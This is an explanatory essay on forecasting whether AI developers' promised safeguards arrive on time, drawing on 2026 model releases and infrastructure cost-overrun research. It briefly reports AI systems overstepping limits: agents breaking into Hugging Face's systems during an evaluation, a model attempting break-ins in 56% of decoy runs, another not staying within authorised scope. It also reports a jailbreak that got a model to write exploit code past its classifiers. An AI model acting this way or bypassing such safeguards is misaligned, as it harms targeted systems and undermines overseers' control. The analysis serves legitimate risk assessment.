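# Estimating whether promised technical countermeasures will arrive on time

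## What a release decision assumes about defences that do not exist yet

In AI safety, a technical countermeasure is a tool or repair that makes harm from an AI system less likely. Examples include detectors for machine-written text, watermarks in generated images, monitors that stop misuse, and patches for software that a model could attack. Developers and governments often announce such defences before they work, and sometimes accept a risk today because they expect a defence later. Estimating whether a promised countermeasure will arrive on time means finding out how often earlier promises were kept and judging the new one by that record.

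Estimating whether a countermeasure will arrive on time helps an AI company decide whether to release a new model. Before release, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI tests whether the model could help somebody break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. A release threshold is the level of capability, or of estimated harm, above which the company will not release the model without further protection. It is hard to decide how to account for protection that has been promised but is not yet available.

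Suppose a developer expects a release to cause 100 units of harm a year and will accept no more than 50. A misuse monitor, due in three months, would cut the harm by 60. If the developer subtracts all 60 today, it gets 40 and releases the model. If it thinks the monitor has only an even chance of working, it subtracts 30, gets 70, and keeps the same model in-house. The amount subtracted today for a future defence is the credit, and the amount left out because the defence may be late, partial or weak is the discount. Even if the monitor arrives on time and works as promised, full credit slightly understates the harm, because the monitor does nothing for the first three months.

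A promised countermeasure is a technical defence that someone announces or pledges before it works, with a stated or implied date. It arrives in three stages: it is released, it performs as its makers claimed, and it comes into wide use, meaning that most of the people who need it have it. The time between stages depends on the type of defence. A filter on the developer's own servers is in wide use the day it is released, because every request passes through it, so the open question is whether it performs as claimed. With a software patch, the long wait tends to be for people to install it.

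A developer with a model above its threshold can rely on safeguards that already run in or around the model, which testers can attack before release. It can rely on safeguards it promises to add, for which the evidence is its own plan and record. Or it can rely on hardening, which means making systems harder to attack, for example by finding and installing fixes. Software vendors, hospital IT staff and volunteer maintainers of open-source code do most of the hardening, and the developer does not control their schedules.

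### The adaptation buffer and its price

The argument for taking other people's future defences into account is that they may have time to put them in place. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this time the adaptation buffer. It begins when a capability first appears in a leading model and ends when the capability is widely available.

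Toner notes that training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. Trying to keep a capability out of the wrong hands forever therefore means policing more and more people with less and less success. Toner would rather treat the time before a capability becomes widely available as a warning period, in which society knows what attackers will soon have and can prepare for it.

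Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can push back its end by keeping new models private for a while, and bring its start forward by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. She does not claim this will be enough. The buffer could be too short, overhauling infrastructure security could be too hard, or a new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking.

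Two rough estimates suggest that defenders have a buffer of months, which is a short time for a water utility. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, estimates from past trends that openly downloadable models lag the frontier by about eight months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many rivals to match its strongest cyber model within six to twelve months.

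Ee and Kraprayoon defend managed access, the practice of giving a capable model to selected defenders first, but they acknowledge its drawbacks. It delays the model's benefits for everyone else, makes a developer's claims hard to check because few outsiders can test the model, and divides organisations into those with the tool and those without. Their main criticism is that access alone does very little to strengthen defences. Hospitals, ports and utilities lack the staff to turn a model into working defences, so somebody has to decide who needs help first, build tools that fit those organisations, and send people to install them. They compare this to China's Covid policy, where lockdowns gave the country two years to prepare, but weaker vaccines and low uptake among the elderly led to a wave of deaths once the restrictions ended. Developers repeat that mistake if they base a release decision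 on how much time defenders will have, without considering what defenders will do with it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, gave the large increase in capability as the reason. The model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a programme that instead gave the model to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations to find and fix flaws in their own code. General users would get models of this class after Anthropic had built safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky model and gave no date.

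On 22 May, in the first progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for general release. Release would follow "in the near future", once Anthropic had them. Maintainers were also behind on patching, having fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. On 2 June Anthropic repeated that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

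So Anthropic released the countermeasure a week after describing it as undeveloped. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also drew attention to the speed of the turnaround, under three months from the April decision. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had doubled the staff on the problem in the month before launch. Another part is probably that it lowered its standard. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. A week later it shipped strong safeguards that were, by its own account, imprecise, with filters that would also catch harmless requests. Dropping part of a specification is a common way to meet a deadline, and anyone counting on-time arrivals has to decide whether to treat that as a success.

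The protections in place at launch were substantial. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with attempts to copy the new model by training another on its answers. Anthropic also kept all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners.

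Most of what Anthropic expected but did not yet have on 9 June (narrower filters, wider access for vetted researchers) would make the model more useful but not safer. The exception was the repair of new jailbreaks. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and it counted on catching new ones before anyone used them at scale.

That expectation was first tested within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable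 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic argued that its safeguards had performed as claimed. It said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. By that account, the bypass only got through requests that the filters block as a precaution. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but its claim has some outside support. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, as Jacobs also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, and according to Anthropic it found them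 extraordinarily strong. Most likely, the safeguards met Anthropic's standard but failed the government's, which nobody had written down beforehand. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

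### Astra

OpenAI did the reverse, slowing down first and releasing afterwards. On 7 August 2026 the company said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a cyber evaluation in July. It restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August.

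On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a single high-level goal. Astra had built a working exploit chain that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the machine underneath.

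OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release anyway, and several of them could be measured. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves roughly one in twelve to be stopped by classifiers, tighter limits on accounts that look risky, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and halt unauthorised actions. OpenAI also reports that in a test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

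OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest cyber functions. A developer that withholds a function does not need to count on a future defence against its misuse. Anthropic made the same split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 1 September, OpenAI's own testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks on Astra's safeguards. OpenAI began the rollout two days later, as AFP (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

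OpenAI did not reach the same judgement about its next model. The company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

### What the two companies still owed

Both releases left a trail of things that the developers expected to deliver later.

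| Expected at release or soon after | Date of the statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms from Fable 5's filters | 9 June | The first change went the wrong way: the classifier of 1 July flags more harmless requests |
| Wider access to Mythos 5 for vetted security teams, "soon" | 9 June | Anthropic opened a three-tier programme on 6 October, which includes the newer Mythos 5.1 |
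| A shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks | 30 June | On 1 September OpenAI described a common rating system, apparently the same effort, as still in the making |
| Access to Astra's cyber functions beyond the first testers, through a programme named Daybreak Blue | 1 September | OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November; the title does not mention Daybreak Blue |

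None of these promises included a date. The access programme was promised "soon" and took about seventeen weeks, which could count as late or on time depending on who sets the deadline. Anyone calculating an on-time rate from such promises has to set a rule for scoring vague ones before looking at the outcomes.

### Expected defences in the safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and a rule on whether to count safeguards that don't exist yet would most likely appear there. Axios reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Read literally, that gives future safeguards no credit, at least near the Critical level. The test for release is looser, because OpenAI itself decides when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe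 harm, and it made that decision for Astra with some testing unfinished.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing the training of models it could not control, but Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Its reason, quoted by Axios, was that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stops while others carry on without strong protections. This change concerns training more than release, and Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview two months later. But the reasoning allows a developer to proceed without a finished safeguard because of what its competitors are doing, and it sets no limit on how far the developer can go.

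In announcing these releases, neither company cited a rule for how much an expected safeguard, or hardening by other people, may count towards a decision to release. The announcements are good evidence of how the companies justified their decisions in public, but the frameworks themselves could still contain such a rule. OpenAI's framework may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was redrafting it, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers the protections at each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

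The closest thing to a rule on when a release decision can count a defence is a proposal that OpenAI made to the whole industry on 30 November. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. They would also accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, and revise those limits as safety work, cyber defence and human abilities improve. Under such a scheme, hardening would raise the limits only once it had happened, not when it was forecast. So far this is a standard that OpenAI has proposed for others to join, and it is still undecided which stage of a defence's arrival would count as an improvement in cyber defence.

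## How a reference-class forecast is calculated

A developer that expects a misuse monitor in three months has usually based that date on the tasks left, the engineers available, and the problems it can foresee. Forecasters call this the inside view. The outside view starts instead with what happened to similar past projects. Those projects are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome, such as arriving on time, occurred among them.

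The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence department's research agency. A publisher forecasting a novel's sales knows something about its author and plot, and something about how novels sell in general. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on what they know about the particular case, even when that information is thin and unreliable, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out.

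This makes plans too optimistic. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps that each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky observed that the padded date tends to stay too close to the original one.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes running into the problem himself. In the 1970s he persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making, and he put together a team to write the textbook. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked every member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum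 development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or needed more than ten, and he rated the present team slightly below average.

Fox knew all this, yet a few minutes earlier he had written down an estimate like everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest. In the version Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, which Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, schools rarely used the book. In Kahneman's later version, they never used it. Under either version, a defence with the same history would count as released six years late and never widely used.

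Kahneman calls the match between "seven to ten years" and the actual eight a fluke, and Fox was working from memory, so the match does not prove the method. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen class gives a rough idea of the answer, and here it showed that the team's own estimates were not even close.

### Choosing the class and placing the case in it

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure that doesn't require the forecaster to guess which particular things will go wrong. He starts by choosing a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. He then uses reliable records to find the distribution of outcomes in the class, including the extremes. Finally, he places the new project in that distribution.

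In his class of 172 finished road projects, 40% had run over budget by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of going over budget should therefore add 32% to the estimate, so a road estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £132 million. A planner who accepts a 50% risk adds 15%, and one who accepts a 10% risk adds 45%.

The first practical use of a reference-class forecast was in October 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that reviewers applied figures from a class of 46 rail projects. They calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80%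 chance. They thought both figures were probably too low, because the tram project was at an earlier stage than the rail projects had been when their budgets were set.

For a promised countermeasure, the distribution would be of delays, and the developer would again have to choose how much risk of an overrun to accept. Flyvbjerg recommends the figure with a 50% chance of being exceeded only to investors with many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another. A developer that releases a dangerous model before its monitor is ready cannot make up for a late monitor with an early one elsewhere, so it should plan for the delay that 80% or 90% of past cases stayed within.

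Some cases are better than the rest of their class, and the forecast has to account for that. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller addition only if the planners have evidence that they estimate better than their colleagues did. Kahneman and Tversky offered a formula instead. Suppose a publisher intuitively expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, it could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of the correlation between its forecasts and actual sales. The corrected forecast is 60% of the way from the average to the intuitive estimate, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

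In a hypothetical case, a developer says a monitor will take three months, similar monitors took 14 months on average, and the correlation between developers' estimates and actual times is 0.3. The formula gives a forecast of 14 − 0.3 × (14 − 3), or about 10.7 months. If the correlation were zero, the forecast would stay at 14 months.

The formula can mislead when the estimate comes from someone else's announcement, because it assumes that a promise of three months is unusual within the class. If every developer in the class had promised three months, another such promise would carry no information about this monitor, and the forecast should again be 14.

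Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 shrinks the range by only 8%. Kahneman and Tversky had not tested these procedures systematically when they proposed them; tests on finished projects came later.

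### Optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Fox and his colleagues had no reason to deceive one another. Flyvbjerg calls their kind of error optimism bias and distinguishes it from strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved.

The distinction came out of a dispute over Lovallo and Kahneman's article. In his reply, *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2003) objected that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. His study of transport projects found that forecasters had kept making errors of the same size and frequency for 70 years, and he thought it unlikely that whole professions would fail to learn for so long if their mistakes were honest. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, also ruled out poor data and crude models as the main cause. Such errors should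 scatter around zero, but the average error was clearly different from zero in four of the five sets of forecasts he examined.

The argument from learning is weaker than it looks. Lovallo and Kahneman answered that we can't simply assume experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes. Someone who plans one tunnel in a career and leaves before it opens has little chance to learn from it. The comparison between rail and road is better evidence. Rail projects typically compete for grants, so a city that makes its railway look cheap can win money that would have gone elsewhere, while road funding tends to come in blocks. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of rail projects and no road projects. But they acknowledge that planners also build more roads than railways, which gives them more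 chances to learn.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman kept talking, and Kahneman interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York. According to Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, they eventually agreed that both causes operate, with optimism present nearly everywhere and misrepresentation increasing with the stakes and political pressure.

Developing a promised safeguard may be more like developing a computer game than building a tunnel. Game companies release many titles and soon learn how accurate their schedules were, so sincere over-optimism should fade. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that many of these companies still announce release dates they miss, and attribute this to an attempt to pre-empt sales of competing products.

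An AI developer also gains if regulators and customers believe that a monitor is coming, because it can then release its model and earn money from it now. The consequences of a missed date come later and fall partly on other people. The developer also knows much more than outsiders about how the work is going. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list all of these conditions (diverging interests, unequal information, different time horizons, unclear accountability) among those that make deception more likely. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has knowingly misstated a date, and in June 2026 Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 arrived sooner than its statements had suggested. Still, an outsider cannot safely treat a developer's date as an honest guess that only needs correcting for optimism.

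In principle, the outside view deals with both problems because it starts from past outcomes rather than promises, but getting people to use it is difficult. Honest planners will welcome a method that improves their forecasts, while Flyvbjerg points out that those who deliberately distort their estimates have little reason to. If they do the calculation themselves, they could also pick a flattering reference class, or word a promise so vaguely that nobody can tell whether they kept it.

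Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent reviewers to make the forecast, and penalties for misleading ones. The UK transport ministry went some way towards this. Under its arrangement, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a local authority has to pay at least half of any cost increase within an agreed allowance and all of any increase beyond it. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to commit to restricting the model if the monitor isn't ready by the promised date.

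### Small samples

Promised AI countermeasures are recent, so a careful search might find only a dozen, far fewer than the 172 road projects. In an invented example, a search finds 12 promises, and a countermeasure counts as having arrived when it is released. Four were released by their due date, five missed it, and three are not yet due. Those three are censored cases, meaning that nobody can know their outcomes yet.

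Dividing the four promises kept on time by all 12 gives an on-time rate of 33%, but this treats the three pending promises as broken. Treating them as kept gives seven out of 12, or 58%. Leaving them out gives four out of nine, or 44%, which is the best of these simple counts.

The forecaster has to leave out every promise that is not yet due, even if the defence has already arrived. Suppose one of the three pending defences arrives early. Counting it as a success while ignoring the other two would raise the rate to five out of ten, because the count would include early successes but omit promises that might still fail.

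Nine cases provide little information about the underlying rate. A developer that keeps 30% of its promises in the long run would keep four or more out of nine a little over a quarter of the time. Forecasters often express this uncertainty by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the data, and updating it with the number of promises kept.

A widely used prior for rates is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds half a success and half a failure to the record. With four successes and five failures, the updated distribution is Beta(4.5, 5.5). Its mean is 4.5 divided by 10, or 0.45, and there is a 90% probability that the true rate lies between roughly 0.2 and 0.7. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take nearly 70 resolved promises.

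The prior matters more when nearly all the outcomes are the same. If developers had missed all nine dates, the raw rate would be an implausible zero, and the prior would raise it to 5%. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses the same prior to estimate how often a threatening invention causes human extinction, which has never happened. His estimates run from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on how he counts inventions, and he warns that they depend heavily on the prior.

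Even the wide interval is too narrow if the cases are not independent. Several of the nine promises might come from one company in one year. A single bad month there, such as OpenAI's after its agents broke into Hugging Face, could delay all of them, and they would then give a forecaster little more information than one promise.

### Using the promises that are not yet due

Leaving out pending promises wastes information. A defence announced nine months ago that has not yet appeared is evidence against quick arrival, even if it arrives later. Survival curves use this evidence, just as they do in medical trials for patients who are still alive when the trial ends. They track the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened, and each case counts for as long as it has been observed.

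To draw a curve for the 12 promises, the forecaster needs to know when each defence arrived or, if it has not arrived, how long ago it was announced. Suppose that all of them were due 12 months after the announcement. Four arrived on time, in months 4, 7, 10 and 12. Three arrived late, in months 15, 18 and 24, and two are overdue after 20 and 30 months. The other three are not yet due and were announced three, six and nine months ago. At each arrival, the forecaster multiplies the share still outstanding by the fraction of cases still being tracked just before it that did not arrive at that time.

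| Month of arrival | Cases still under watch just before | Share not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 91% |
| 7 | 9 | 81% |
| 10 | 7 | 69% |
| 12 | 6 | 58% |
| 15 | 5 | 46% |
| 18 | 4 | 35% |
| 24 | 2 | 17% |

The curve gives a 42% chance of arrival by month 12, slightly below the 44% from the nine resolved cases, because it includes the months in which the pending promises had not arrived. It also shows how late a late defence tends to be, which the on-time rate does not. Half of the promises should have arrived by month 15. The end of the curve is not very reliable, since the last step depends on two cases.

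The method assumes that censored cases are otherwise like the rest. If developers have recently started promising harder things, those recent promises will turn out worse than the curve predicts.

Abandoned projects need to be counted separately from pending ones. About 40% of the teams that Fox remembered gave up. A forecaster who treated them as pending would draw a curve that reaches 100% by year ten, when only 60% of the teams ever finished. AI developers seldom announce that they have dropped a safeguard, so a forecaster needs a rule for when silence counts as abandonment.

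### Combining several classes

Partial pooling combines a small but more relevant class, such as a dozen promises about AI defences, with a larger but less relevant one, such as finished software projects in general. It counts the larger class as a limited number of extra cases.

Suppose 25% of a large class of software projects finished on time, and the forecaster counts that class as ten cases. Adding 2.5 successes and ten cases to the narrow class's four successes in nine cases gives 6.5 out of 19, or 34%. If the large class counted as 40 cases, the rate would be 29%. If the narrow class grew to 90 resolved promises with 40 kept, the ten added cases would have little effect, and the estimate would be 42.5%.

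The weight given to the broad class should depend on how much on-time rates differ among the narrow classes within it. If watermarks, monitors and patches all have nearly the same record, the broad class should get a large weight. When there are enough narrow classes, a statistical model can estimate the weight from the data. With only one small class, the forecaster has to choose the weight and should show the result for several choices.

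When reference classes don't nest inside each other, a forecaster can take a weighted average. Freitas-Groff did this to estimate the risk that an AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070, using classes such as new species, past inventions and product defects. His estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The type of average also mattered. For species driven extinct by a newly dominant one, the arithmetic mean was 6.69%, about 13 times the geometric mean of 0.524%. The choice matters less for on-time rates, which are rarely so close to zero. For rates of 20%, 44% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 41% and the geometric mean is 38%.

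### The reference class problem

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would make Fable 5's filters reject fewer harmless requests. This promise belongs to several classes: software improvements with no firm date, safety measures announced by AI companies, Anthropic's other promises, and adjustments to filters that already work. Each class may have a different on-time rate, and nothing in the promise itself determines which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that some version of it affects any theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not only theories that define probability as a frequency.

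Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the difficulty of choosing a reference class with an example from publishing. A forecaster can compare a new book with others by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the best statistics but mixes very different books. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to include an outcome like the new book's. Kahneman and Tversky lean towards books on the same topic, a choice based on judgement rather than calculation.

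They also suggested making more cases comparable by changing the quantity being forecast. The costs of developing two unrelated products have little in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets reflect how realistic the planners were. The same should work for defences. A watermark and a hospital software patch take very different amounts of time, but a forecaster can compare how long each took relative to its promised time.

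With enough data, a forecaster can also test whether cases belong in the same reference class, though a dozen promises are too few for this. For the British transport ministry, Flyvbjerg grouped types of project only where tests suggested that they had a similar risk of going over budget.

Because forecasters can choose the reference class, each side can pick one that suits it, which critics call reference-class tennis. Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but doesn't think it defeats the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, and laying them out shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That defence works only if the forecaster publishes all the plausible classes, and it is more convincing if the forecaster picked them before looking at the outcomes.

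### Whether AI has usable reference classes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that no reference class can support a probability for it. Without a reference class or a tested theory, an estimate is only a guess, and the guesses differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the experienced forecasters put it very close to zero.

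Forecasters' track records can't settle the matter either, because extinction is at most a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing that the second forecaster is worse would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, even with the scoring rule that separates them faster.

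But they say the objection is a matter of degree. They place coin tosses at one end, followed by car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data used. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are further along, because such an exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an agreement or a forced change of currency. They place extinction beyond all of these.

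Dated promises of defences probably belong somewhere between car accidents and political events as subjects for forecasting. Companies make many of them, most come due within months or a few years, and anyone can check whether the promised defence was released. Neither kept nor missed dates are rare, so bad forecasting shows up quickly. For example, if a forecaster gave each of the nine resolved promises a 90% chance of being kept, and the promises were independent, the chance of four or fewer being kept would be less than 1 in 1,000.

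People describe nearly every project as unprecedented. Flyvbjerg calls this habit uniqueness bias, and cites research on IT projects in which managers who thought their project was unique performed significantly worse than others. California had never built a high-speed railway, but other places had built dozens. NASA's leadership refused to call even the Moon landings unprecedented, because the basic knowledge and technology already existed.

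The objection still applies to some promised defences. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant record behind it. A promise to monitor systems that outperform their human overseers may be more like that cure than like a software release, because it depends on a discovery nobody has made. A base rate from past filters and patches would probably be too optimistic.

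There are many precedents for forecasting whether a monitor will be released on time, but it is harder to forecast whether it will stop attackers who use a more capable model than any before, because older defences never faced such attackers. A high rate of on-time release therefore doesn't justify an equally high estimate that the defence will perform as claimed.

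## Counts of finished projects in other fields

Governments have been forecasting the cost of roads and railways for a century, so researchers can check how accurate the forecasts were. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and finished between 1927 and 1998.

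Each project's estimate dates from the decision to build, and its actual cost comes from the accounts at completion, with both adjusted for inflation. Of these projects, 86% cost more than estimated.

| What was built | Average overrun | Projects counted | Spread of overruns (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 167 | 29.9 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 33 | 62.4 |
| Railways | 44.7% | 58 | 38.4 |
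| All three together | 28% | 258 | 39 |

The closest figure here to an on-time rate is the 14% of projects that met or beat their cost estimate. That standard is strict, since a road that ran 1% over budget counts as a failure. If a 10% overrun had been acceptable, 40% of the road projects in Flyvbjerg's later class of 172 would have passed. Anyone counting AI defences also has to decide whether a monitor that arrives a week late counts as a missed deadline.

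The team collected every project for which they could get both figures, 343 in all, and rejected 85. In 27 cases they could not establish that the figures were reliable, and 12 projects were too old for them to correct for inflation. In the other 46, somebody had calculated the "final" cost before the work was finished, so rejecting them amounted to leaving out censored cases. A railway abandoned halfway never gets a final cost either, so the 14% describes only completed projects. A count of promised AI defences that used the same rule would miss all the ones that developers quietly dropped.

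The true record is probably worse than the table shows. Managers of projects that went badly over budget have good reasons not to share their accounts, and those who do share them can often choose the most flattering of several estimates. The researchers could check this only for a set of Swedish road projects, where the national auditor had published the figures and such selection did not seem to be a problem. Overruns on those projects were significantly higher than for the roads in the sample as a whole.

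### The dispute over the transport data

Project promoters have long objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build. Estimates improve as engineers settle the design, so an early figure is bound to be rough. The project may also change, as when Los Angeles added better crossings, fences and pavements to its Blue Line light railway at substantial cost. Critics of the comparison say the safer line is a different project from the one originally budgeted.

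Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the accuracy of the early estimate is what matters, because decision-makers relied on it, and that the errors are too lopsided to come from roughness alone. As for changes of scope, promoters often leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to pay for later, because the project is more likely to win approval without it.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reopened the argument in 2018 with *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They rejected the claims that costs are generally underestimated and that planners lie about them, and gave more weight to ordinary causes such as changes in scope. Flyvbjerg and 13 colleagues replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They accused the critics of mixing estimates from different project stages and selecting data idiosyncratically, and maintained that the root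 cause of overruns is biased judgement rather than scope.

The evidence for lying is the weaker part of the original study. It rests on the pattern of errors and an earlier set of interviews with American transit planners, and the study acknowledges that this is not final proof. For someone who only wants to know how far to trust an estimate on the day of the decision, the cause of the errors matters less than the choice of baseline. For a promised AI defence, the baseline should be the date and specification the developer gave when it decided to accept the risk. If the developer later announces a new date and meets it, that does not count as keeping the original promise.

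### Railways that opened without the passengers

A second dataset covers how much people used what was built. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) compares forecast and actual traffic for 208 projects in 14 countries. Rail passenger numbers were on average 51.4% below forecast, and nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. Road traffic was on average 9.5% above forecast. About as many road forecasts were too low as too high, but half were wrong by more than 20%.

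These railways were running, but they carried about half of the promised passengers. Similarly, a watermark released on time but checked by only half the expected websites would count as a complete success if forecasters looked only at release dates. Judging by the rail figures, forecasters need a separate rate for wide use, which could be much lower than the rate for release.

### Software and weapons

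Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also reviewed cost data for several hundred other projects, including power plants, weapons and IT systems, and found them at least as prone to underestimation as transport. The figures for IT are much less precise. In a 2002 review for the British Treasury, the consultants Mott MacDonald suggested raising the estimated cost of an IT system by 10% to 200%, and that of standard civil engineering by 3% to 44%. Flyvbjerg reproduces both ranges and notes that neither is based on a probability distribution, so a planner cannot tell how large an increase for IT would be enough in 80% of cases.

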